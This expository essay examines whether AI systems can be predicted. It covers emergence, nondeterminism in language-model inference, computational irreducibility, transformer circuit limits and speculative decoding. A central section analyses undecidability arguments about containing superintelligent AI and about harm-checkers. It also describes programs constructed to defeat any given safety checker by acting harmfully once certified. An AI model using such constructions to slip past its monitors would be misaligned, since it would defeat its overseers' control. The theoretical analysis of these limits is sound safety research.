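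But a single-bit answer is never deep, however long it took to find. If a computation runs for a year to determine whether an agent deletes a backup, one of the two programs "print 0" and "print 1" gives the right answer at once, and the year's work went into finding out which one.

### Weak emergence

In philosophy, an emergent feature is roughly one that belongs to a whole system and seems new or surprising given what people know about its parts. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) traces a more exact version, commonly called weak emergence, to the philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman. On their account, a feature is emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the interactions of the parts. The position of an ideal pendulum isn't emergent, because the formula x(t) = A cos(ωt) gives it for any time t. There seems to be no such formula for a pinball, so one has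 to follow the ball from bounce to bounce.

Pinball is hard to predict because of both emergence and chaos. Emergence means that even a predictor who knew the ball's exact position and speed would still have to work through the bounces. Because of chaos, the small errors in measurements from ordinary instruments would soon make the predicted bounces wrong, even with unlimited computing power.

Weak emergence depends on irreducibility, without which calling a feature emergent would only reflect the current limits of knowledge. Philosophers in the 1940s expected features to stop being emergent once science had explained them, but Bedau and Huneman wanted a kind of emergence that would last. A weakly emergent feature can be derived only by simulation, and that is true for every observer, however clever, only if the process has no shortcut. Otherwise, one could compute the final state directly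 and read the feature off it.

A system can be irreducible without all its properties being weakly emergent. Even if there is no shortcut to rule 30's exact rows, the rule directly implies that the pattern from one black cell is 2n + 1 cells wide at row n. Surprise isn't enough for weak emergence either. The nested triangles of rule 90 may surprise people who see only the rule, but they can be derived from Lucas's theorem without a simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi doubts that irreducibility can support this account of emergence, because irreducibility rules out only the most demanding kinds of prediction.

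AI researchers usually use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that small models lack and larger ones show, sometimes abruptly. This makes it hard to forecast what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do, but it doesn't establish that the finished model is irreducible. For example, if a larger model suddenly learned to multiply reliably, you could predict its answers with a pocket calculator instead of running the model.

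### Random sampling

Language models pick tokens by random draws, which would prevent exact prediction even in a trivial system. A program that tosses a coin and prints "yes" or "no" does almost no computation, but nobody can reliably predict its next word.

In practice, the "coin" is usually a short program that expands a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. The sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity, and an outsider can't predict it only because they don't have the seed. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, lets users set a seed for each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the same input and seed always give the same sample. The other remedy, always choosing the most likely token, is applied by setting the "temperature" to 0.

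### Small numerical differences between runs

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different texts on the same hardware. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078125. If either small number is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when the other is added.

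Such a difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. From that word on, the model was continuing a different text in each run.

The order of addition varies because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size changes with the load on the server, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Willison (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this changing load was the main cause of the variation. Many engineers had previously blamed processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

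Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated this effect from other possible causes. When they ran each sequence alone twice, the most likely token never changed. When they ran the sequences in batches of 32, it changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%) in a small model, always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Even one change can alter everything after it, and on a set of maths problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

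Differences in hardware can also change a model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on a mathematics contest, AIME 2024, with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, although that is less than three of the 30 questions. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero.

Engineers can also remove the variation by fixing the order of addition. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical runs this way, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In its tests of 50 trials, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced just one in deterministic mode. In *LLM-42* (2026), the system instead generates tokens the fast way, checks them against a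 fixed computation and redoes any that differ.

Some of these "deterministic" modes still don't always give repeatable output. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) required that, on a fixed set-up, the same prompt and initial sampler state give scores that match to the last bit, however the server schedules the work. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular server, in four configurations. Three of the four passed every test with one Llama model, but all four failed in every category with a Gemma model, for instance when the server processed a long prompt in pieces. Qin and colleagues then built an engine with a machine-checked proof that its scheduling and memory management can't change the results. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly, but there is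 no fundamental obstacle to repeatable output.

### What stays after the randomness is gone

A fixed seed and a fixed order of operations make the model's text repeatable, but neither provides a way to predict that text with less work than running the model. If the computation has no such shortcut, controlling everything else more carefully won't create one. A developer could replace the system with a simpler one that has a shortcut, but would then be predicting a different system.

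Irreducibility is in one respect a milder problem than chaos. Anyone with a program and its input can run a copy before letting the original act, whereas nobody can copy the atmosphere exactly to forecast next month's weather. The copy takes as much computation as the original, but it can still give the prediction in advance. For an agent, the copy also needs the same surroundings, and an agent that learns of the prediction may defy it.

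Removing randomness isn't always desirable. Joshi and colleagues object that a single repeatable answer hides the other answers a model might have given, including rare dangerous ones. That is a good reason to keep sampling when the aim is to forecast how often a behaviour will occur in a system that samples in use, but randomness only hinders exact prediction.

| Source of unpredictability | What the predictor lacks | What would remove it |
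|---|---|---|
| Chaos | The exact starting state | Exact knowledge of the start; a better measurement only extends the forecast |
| Algorithmic randomness | Data that has no shorter description | A copy of the data |
| Random sampling | The random numbers behind the draws | A known seed, or always choosing the most likely token |
| Numerical differences between runs | The order in which the machine will add and round | A fixed order of operations on a fixed set-up |
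| Weak emergence | A way to derive a broad feature without simulation | Nothing, if the feature is truly weakly emergent; finding a shortcut would show that it wasn't |
| Computational irreducibility | A method that takes much less work than the process | Nothing, for that process; running a copy gives the answer at full cost |

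## The argument from undecidability

Running a copy of a program shows what the original will do, provided the run ends. If an agent has no fixed stopping time, a copy that runs for a year without deleting a backup doesn't show that the agent never will. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program gives the right answer in every case. Several papers argue that "will this AI system do harm?" is undecidable, and some conclude that nobody can contain or predict a sufficiently advanced AI.

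### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

The basic result goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. No program can determine, for every program p and every input x, whether p eventually halts on x. Suppose there were such a program, H. Someone could then use it to write another program, G, which takes the text of a program p as its input and does the following:

1. Ask H whether p halts when its input is its own text.
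2. If H answers "yes", loop forever. If H answers "no", halt.

When G is run on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it will halt, and halts if H reports that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026) emphasises in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that the difficulty is one-sided. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If such a method existed, running it alongside the first would eventually show whether any given program halts, and the halting problem is undecidable.

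Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost any question about what programs do. It covers any property that depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof reduces the halting problem to each such question. Suppose that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property, and that some program q has it. To find out whether T halts on input I, we can write a program that first runs T on I and, if T halts, behaves like q. This program has the property if T halts on I and lacks it otherwise, so a method for deciding the property would also decide halting. If the silent program has the property instead, the same construction works with a q that lacks it.

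### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI, and a journal version followed in 2021. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether a program R will harm humans when its input D describes the state of the world. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that someone has written down a precise and reliable set of control rules. Their argument then goes:

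1. For any program T and input I, there is a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if that run ends, carries out a harmful procedure.
2. Running T on I is only computation and harms nobody. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.
3. A perfect harm-checker would be right about HaltHarm for every T and I, so it would decide the halting problem.
4. No program decides the halting problem, so there is no perfect harm-checker.
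5. A superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, so no program can decide whether such a machine will do harm.
6. To contain the machine is to stop it when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. This requires the decision that premise 5 rules out, so containment is impossible.

The first four steps are a valid proof. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a related claim, that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is intelligent or contained. Rice's theorem applies only to input–output behaviour, and Fox argues that these traits also depend on how a machine computes its outputs. For instance, a machine might write a secret in its memory and then erase it. An observer of the memory could have read the secret, even though the machine's outputs would be the same if it had never written it. This is a fair point about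 the scope of Rice's theorem, but the HaltHarm proof doesn't use that theorem. Fox also shows that some properties outside the scope of Rice's theorem are undecidable.

### From all programs to one system

The first four steps rule out a single checker that is right about all programs, but they don't show that any particular program is impossible to judge. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, though he accepts that they can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. He deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

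Premise 5 is meant to extend the result from all programs to one machine, and it is partly right. If a single program can run any other program, its inputs can vary as widely as programs do. Suppose the file-tidying agent does whatever it is told, and someone writes: "Run this program, and if it finishes, delete the backups." Whether the agent deletes them depends on whether the program halts, and no checker can correctly predict the outcome for every instruction of this kind.

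Besides being able to run any program, the agent must also be able and willing to do the harm afterwards. If it has read-only access to the backups, it can run any program and still never delete them, so a checker can correctly answer "no" for every input. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's language contains an operation that harms humans, but it doesn't follow that some input will make the machine use that operation.

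It is easy to show that some input would make the obedient agent delete a backup, because someone could tell it to, but the question of which inputs would do so is undecidable.

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it with the "busy beaver" problem of finding how many symbols a small Turing machine can write on a blank tape before it halts. When they wrote, the record for five states was a machine that ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines appeared never to halt, but nobody had proved it. They reasoned that if people can't settle this for such tiny machines, a superintelligence must be harder. Although the general problem is undecidable, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case in 2024, working through one family of machines at a time and producing a computer-checked proof.

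Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people are confident, for all practical purposes, that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, although nobody has proved it. The researchers doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence. They may be right, but their doubt is a judgement about such machines and does not follow from the halting theorem.

### Checkers that may answer "cannot tell"

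Premise 6 sets a very demanding standard for containment, because the control program must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A sound checker meets an easier standard, because it must never approve an unsafe system but may reject or fail to judge some safe ones. Such checkers exist, since a program that rejects everything is one. The practical question is how many useful systems a sound checker rejects.

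Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Another option is to let the program run and intercept the forbidden operation. For HaltHarm, a monitor could let T run indefinitely and block the harmful procedure if T ever reached it. The monitor would have to recognise harm when it was about to happen, which is hard outside a toy example, but it wouldn't have to solve the halting problem.

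A sound checker can never be complete, however. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any sound checker C, a safe program that C must miss. The program searches for a certificate from C that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If C issued a certificate, the program would find it and perform the operation, and C would be unsound. So C never certifies the program, the search goes on forever, and the program is harmless. The program is only slightly longer than C. A better checker will certify more programs, but the same construction will produce a new safe program that it misses.

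Some much more ordinary programs are also hard to certify. One checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so anyone who certified it would have proved the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps and, as expected, saw nothing wrong.

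To see how often such obstacles arise by accident, Pérez-Acle tried all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them for safety and were never wrong. Programs this short can't do much, so the result doesn't carry over to large software, but it shows that an undecidable question can be easy to decide in almost all the cases tested.

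### Architectures that always halt

The halting problem does not arise if every run must end by a fixed time. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore propose that developers build systems that always halt, from operations they have already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to verify arbitrary AI systems. A revised version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), develops the proposal.

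They first point out that an ordinary neural network already halts, because a forward pass takes a fixed amount of work. If the input is L bits long, a tester can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check each output with a "judge function", which takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. If the judge accepts every output, the network is aligned by that standard.

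The fixed input length is essential here, because halting alone would not make alignment decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and misbehaves if T has halted by then. The program stops on every input, but it misbehaves on some n exactly when T halts, so deciding whether it ever misbehaves would require solving the halting problem. A fixed limit on the number of steps would also make alignment decidable, since a program can read only a limited amount of its input before it has to stop.

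Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking every input is intractable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰ possible six-token prompts. They suggest instead running the judge on each output as the system produces it, which takes less computation. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge accepts. Every output the system returns is therefore acceptable, though the substitutes may be useless.

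This guarantee may not hold for an agent, because the loops that produce its tokens and commands may never end on their own. Each loop therefore needs a limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. The limit must be low enough to reach in practice, and they contrast a tractable one, such as 2⁸⁰ steps, with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the number of possible states of a megabit of memory.

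The proposal makes alignment decidable for the systems it covers, but it helps less with building an aligned system. The paper shows that combining simple operations preserves finite running time, but it gives no comparable set of operations that preserve alignment. The filter works for any network that halts, but it leaves the hard part to the judge function, as the authors recognise. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that results from several steps. For example, a command that redefines the variable for a user's home directory may look harmless on its own, and so may a later command that deletes the folder the variable points to.

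Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted systems, arguing that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would need to take in the state of the world to deal with problems like epidemics and climate change. But a general-purpose language can also express very limited programs. Whether a system with a step limit could be useful enough is an engineering question, and every system that people run has some limit on its time and memory.

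### All finite structures, and systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that undecidability is still a problem for finite systems. The reply relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, which can describe, for example, a computer's memory at each moment of a run. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all objects" and "there is an object") that are true in every finite structure.

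The proof is another reduction from halting. For any machine M, one can write a sentence saying that the structure is a complete record of M's run, from the first step to the halting state. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly if M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly if M runs forever. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore confirm every case of a machine running forever, which no program can do.

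Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds on all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct, but it depends on there being no upper bound on the size of those configurations. Melo and colleagues propose a system with a fixed bound, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed finite structure is safe. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular property holds at every size. Programmers can prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length, although no method settles every question of this kind.

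Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even checking a fixed structure can be intractable in the worst case, which Melo and colleagues had already conceded, and that an AI that rewrites itself may end up in a different configuration from the one checked. However, if the AI stays on the same machine, its rewritten code is just another state of that machine's memory, and a search through all the machine's states would include it. The second argument is stronger if the AI can acquire new hardware, because then the number of states has no fixed bound.

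The paper also has a theorem about self-modification, represented by a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. Suppose that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program which never outputs anything counts as unsafe and remains unsafe under Φ. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, since some programs have this property and others don't.

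Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be, but this doesn't follow for every rule. Suppose Φ replaces every program with the same harmful one. The theorem applies, because finding out whether an arbitrary program's status changes requires finding out whether it was safe. Yet if a program is known to be safe, its successor is always unsafe. The stronger claim is true of some rules, but it needs a separate proof.

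The paper also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is too strong as well. A harmless program that adds one exclamation mark to its greeting at each update never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it stays harmless, even if the same update rule would ruin some other program.

The argument still supports a useful warning about unrestricted self-modification, which is that a certificate for one version does not automatically cover the next, and no general method can extend it. Gumbau Mezquita lists several ways to deal with this, all with drawbacks. A developer can allow only a small set of modifications, which limits how far the system can improve. Or the developer can require a checker to approve a proof of safety before each new version is used, which takes time and excludes safe changes whose proofs are too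 long. For a language model whose weights stay fixed in use, the problem mainly arises when the developer trains or releases a new version.

### What a step limit costs

With a limit of T steps, a checker can always find out whether a program does something forbidden: it runs the program in isolation for T steps and looks. A faster checker would have to learn the answer from the program's text, or from a shorter run. Pérez-Acle proves that no such checker can be both much faster and always right. For any checker C, there is a program that does the following:

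1. Ask C whether this very program will perform the forbidden operation within T steps.
2. If C answers "no", perform the operation. If C answers "yes", do nothing.

If C answers early enough, the program has time to do the opposite, and C is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long on this program that too little time remains for the program to do the opposite. The time hierarchy theorem is proved with the same argument, applied here to safety. On a computer that can simulate programs efficiently, it shows that C needs at least a fixed fraction of T steps. The fraction depends on C, so the proof doesn't rule out savings by a constant factor, but it does rule out a checker that always needs only √T steps. The bound holds even though the program's length grows only with log T, since T is the only part of its text that has to change.

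Pérez-Acle built this program for each of eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program built for it for the full T steps was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. One of the seven checked only the first T/2 steps and found nothing, but the program built for it performed the forbidden operation at step T/2 + 3.

The same reasoning applies to a machine with finite memory and no time limit. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so after 2ᵐ steps it must have repeated a state and started to loop. If it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will. It is therefore decidable whether the machine will ever do something forbidden, but a checker that is right about every such machine needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case.

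A question about programs is undecidable if no method answers it correctly in every case. If the number of steps is limited, some method always works, but computational irreducibility means that it takes about as much computation as running the program. People often combine the two ideas. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI will show "undecidable and irreducible behavior". But irreducibility doesn't require undecidability. The colour of the nth cell in rule 30's centre column is decidable for every n, even if there is no shortcut to it. Since real AI systems run on finite machines for a limited time, the limit that matters for them is the amount of computation needed to get the answer.

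That much computation, too, is needed only in the worst case, on a program written with the particular checker in mind. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running the programs for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest, which had 24 instructions. Running them for 128 steps missed none at any length. Random strings of instructions are a poor model of what an AI agent would write, so these rates are weak evidence about agents. But they do show that a short check can be very accurate on programs that nobody designed to defeat it.

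## Whether language models and AI agents are computationally irreducible

Irreducibility is a property of processes that can run for more and more steps, so applying it to AI requires choosing what counts as a step. Within one forward pass, the steps are layers. In a long answer, they are tokens, each of which takes its own forward pass. For an agent, they are commands, each of which also runs other software. Whether the process is irreducible has a different answer in each of these three cases.

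### One forward pass

A typical language model does as much arithmetic for an easy prompt as for a hard one of the same length. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, counted the operations in a small Llama model. It performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation. A longer prompt requires more arithmetic but goes through the same number of layers.

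Theorists study computations like this as circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with:

- AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1;
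- any number of inputs to each gate;
- a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input;
- a depth that stays the same for every input length.

Each input length has its own circuit. The version relevant here requires that a simple program can generate all the circuits, because otherwise the circuits could have answers to undecidable questions built in.

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰, provided that its internal numbers have on the order of log n digits for an input of n tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs translate the network into a circuit one layer at a time. In each layer, attention computes weighted averages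 over the tokens, and a second part then transforms each token's numbers separately. The averages require adding up n numbers, which a circuit of fixed depth can do with majority gates but not with AND, OR and NOT gates alone. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers, such as 96, keeps the total depth fixed.

Predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so if TC⁰ ≠ P, which nobody has proved, no transformer can predict it in a single pass for every starting row and number of steps. This limit applies only to sufficiently large inputs, and a model may handle small ones easily.

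This makes the model slightly easier to predict, because a single pass can't contain a chain of dependent steps that grows with the problem. Prediction still takes a lot of computation, since TC⁰ limits depth and the pass may still require 109 billion operations. But the definition of irreducibility hardly applies to the layers of a fixed model, because it concerns how the work grows with n, and the number of layers doesn't grow.

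One could let the prompt grow instead. The computation in ordinary attention grows roughly as N² for a prompt of N tokens. A predictor that uses the whole prompt needs at least N steps to read it, so a shortcut could at best reduce the growth from N² to N.

### Chain of thought adds steps

When a model reads the tokens it has already written, the depth of the whole computation grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine while writing t tokens. Each token records one step, including the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which its head moved. To work out the next step, the model needs the symbol now under the head, but it has no copy of the tape. It finds the symbol as follows:

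1. It adds up all the head movements so far, which gives the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The computational power that a chain of thought adds to a transformer depends on the number of tokens in the chain. For an input of length n, a chain of about log n tokens adds little. A chain proportional to n lets a transformer simulate any finite automaton, and chains of polynomial length let transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

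If the Turing machine is universal, the prompt can contain any program. There is then no general shortcut for predicting what the transformer will do, for the same reason that there is none for a universal machine.

However, a mathematician chose the weights of these transformers. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The model also attends to all its earlier tokens each time it writes a new one, so its total work grows roughly as t², whereas a predictor who knew which machine the weights imitate could run that machine directly in t steps.

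Nobody has proved that a trained model's weights contain a universal machine. But when a capable model works through rule 30 row by row in its chain of thought, it does the same kind of computation as rule 30. If rule 30 has no shortcut, there is also no shortcut for predicting the model's answer, provided the model answers correctly.

Sikka and Sikka are much more pessimistic about what models can do. They argue that a language model, or an agent built on one, can't correctly perform or check any task that needs more computation than one pass provides. They put that limit at about N²d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the input and d is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help, because each pass still has the same limit and because token budgets are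 too small for many tasks. Token budgets are a real practical constraint, but computation adds up across passes, so a model can do more in total than the limit on one pass allows.

One of their examples fails even for a single pass. They say that multiplying two large n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations by the ordinary method, exceeds the limit. But a prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by their formula the pass performs at least 4n⁴d operations, which is more than n³. An agent can also write a short program to multiply the matrices and run it on an ordinary computer.

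Looped transformers add steps in another way. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that they can do any deterministic computation chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. The TC⁰ limit still applies to a single pass if the number of loops is fixed, as it appears to be in OpenAI's Astra. It wouldn't apply to a model that could loop for as long as a problem required.

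### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, propose that progress on many important tasks requires more computation steps in sequence, not just more computation in parallel. They name computational irreducibility among the ideas they build on. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy Sudoku puzzle at once, for example, but in a hard puzzle the blanks depend on each other, so extra people help much less, even if the total amount of work is the same.

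Formally, they call a problem parallel if it belongs to the class TC. They define TC with majority-gate circuits, but it is the same as the class NC from the discussion of rule 110, so it contains the problems that become much faster to solve with more processors. Any other problem is inherently serial. They hypothesise that this includes:

- **Cellular automata.** The task is to find a cell's colour in a later row, as with rule 110.
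- **Many-body mechanics.** The task is to find where a set of moving particles will be at a later time. Colliding billiard balls can, in principle, carry out any computation.
- **Sequential decisions.** The task is to choose good actions when each action changes the situation. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial.
- **Mathematical questions.** One can write the solution to a school word problem as a graph of calculations, each of which uses earlier results. Evaluating arbitrary graphs of this kind is P-complete.

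All this rests on the unproved assumption that TC ≠ P. If that is false, every problem in P can be parallelised. Liu and colleagues also note that the hardness is worst-case, so a parallel method might solve most of the instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer might be good enough and take little computation. A coarser question can also be easier. For example, a polynomial-time method can tell whether a number is prime, but no known polynomial-time method finds its factors on an ordinary computer.

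The first limit is especially important for mathematical questions. A school word problem has only a handful of steps, so we can infer little about it from how the required depth grows for enormous problems. However, Liu and colleagues cite some practical evidence for the hypothesis. In tests on four sets of mathematics problems, longer chains of thought beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens.

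Inherent seriality and P-completeness are both weaker properties than irreducibility. Liu and colleagues write that rule 110 has to be simulated step by step without shortcuts, which is a stronger claim than P-completeness supports.

A system may also take many steps it doesn't need. Diffusion models, which people mostly use to generate images, start from noise and remove a little of it at each step. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, the whole model can only solve problems in TC⁰, however many steps it takes. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output of fixed size. The researchers also cite diffusion models of language that score about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. So working step by step isn't enough to show that a model is irreducible.

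### Speculative decoding

The software that runs language models often predicts their next tokens to save time. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe the following method:

1. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. It can do this in parallel because the guesses supply the text it needs at each position.
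3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one and starts again. If it accepts them all, it adds one more token from the large model.

If the small model gave a guessed token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software accepts the guess with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model considers more probable than the small model did, each with a chance proportional to the difference. Any given text is then exactly as probable as if the large model had written it alone. In one example, a 38-token sentence took only nine passes of the large model.

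Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, measured how often this works for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, with a still smaller model guessing two tokens at a time:

| Task | First guess accepted | Both guesses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 74.3% | 62.8% |
| Reasoning | 84.5% | 73.2% |
| Tool calls | 83.3% | 75.9% |

Across all guesses, the acceptance rate was 68.7% for plain text, 78.9% for reasoning and 79.8% for tool calls. The method roughly doubled the speed. The easiest tasks seem to vary with the models used. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) used TinyLlama to guess the output of an older Llama model and found the highest acceptance rate in chat. According to *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), some frontier models now include components that guess several tokens ahead.

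So a much smaller computation can often predict the next token. Predicting a whole text this way is another matter. If each guess has an independent 80% chance of matching, the chance that 100 in a row all match is

0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000002,

or about 2 in 10 billion. Speculative decoding works because the large model corrects the first wrong guess before the small model continues. Without those corrections, the small model would soon be continuing a different text.

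The saving also has a ceiling. With an acceptance rate α and γ guesses at a time, each pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. For α = 0.8 this never exceeds 5, however far ahead the small model guesses. A text of 10,000 tokens would still take about 2,000 passes of the large model, one after another. This is a constant factor, which the definition of irreducibility ignores.

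Speculative decoding usually increases the total computation, because the large model evaluates the guesses it rejects as well as every token it keeps. For α = 0.8 and five guesses at a time, Leviathan and colleagues calculate that it generates text 3.69 times as fast but uses 1.63 times as many operations, even if the small model takes no time or computation. The small model's guesses are a computational shortcut only if the large model doesn't check them.

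Acceptance rates also make random text look more predictable than it is. Suppose the large model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the small model gives each 50%. The software accepts 90% of the small model's guesses, but tokens drawn separately from the two models match only half the time.

### Predicting the answer before the text is finished

A forecaster who needs only the final answer can try to get it early by stopping the model partway through its chain of thought and making it answer immediately. If the model would have given the same answer at the end, the remaining steps weren't needed to predict that answer.

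Whether this works depends on the task. A model that has memorized a country's capital can find it in one pass, even if it might write several paragraphs before naming it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on a harder task, combining a series of permutations, or reorderings, of five items. Without writing out the intermediate results, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than picking a number from 1 to 5 at random, so an early answer would be useless as a forecast here.

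The same distinction applies to agents. If an agent lacks a permission that its task requires, a forecaster can predict the failure before the agent runs its first command. But if success depends on whether the last of a series of repairs fixes a program, the early steps may reveal little about the outcome.

### Networks trained to predict automata

Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict cellular automata, whose rules are known exactly. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour. The network was given the first part of a run and had to predict the rest. It was usually right where the pattern was simple. Where the pattern was complicated, it was often roughly right but got the details wrong, and more training helped only up to a point. A network that Wolfram trained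 on the paths of three bodies moving under gravity also did well where the paths were simple and worse where they were complicated.

Wolfram takes the failure on the three-body problem as further evidence of irreducibility, but this evidence is weak because a network can fail for many other reasons. Guo and Liu (2026) identified some of these reasons in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* They gave networks eight steps of an unfamiliar automaton on an 8 × 8 grid and had them predict the next eight. A standard network got 96.3% of cells right, but it predicted all 512 cells over the eight steps correctly in only 18.9% of runs.

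The researchers then changed the network to process each pair of successive grids together, which made it easier to connect a cell's surroundings with what happened next. The new network had fewer parameters and got 99.7% of runs completely right, so irreducibility can't have caused the first network's failure.

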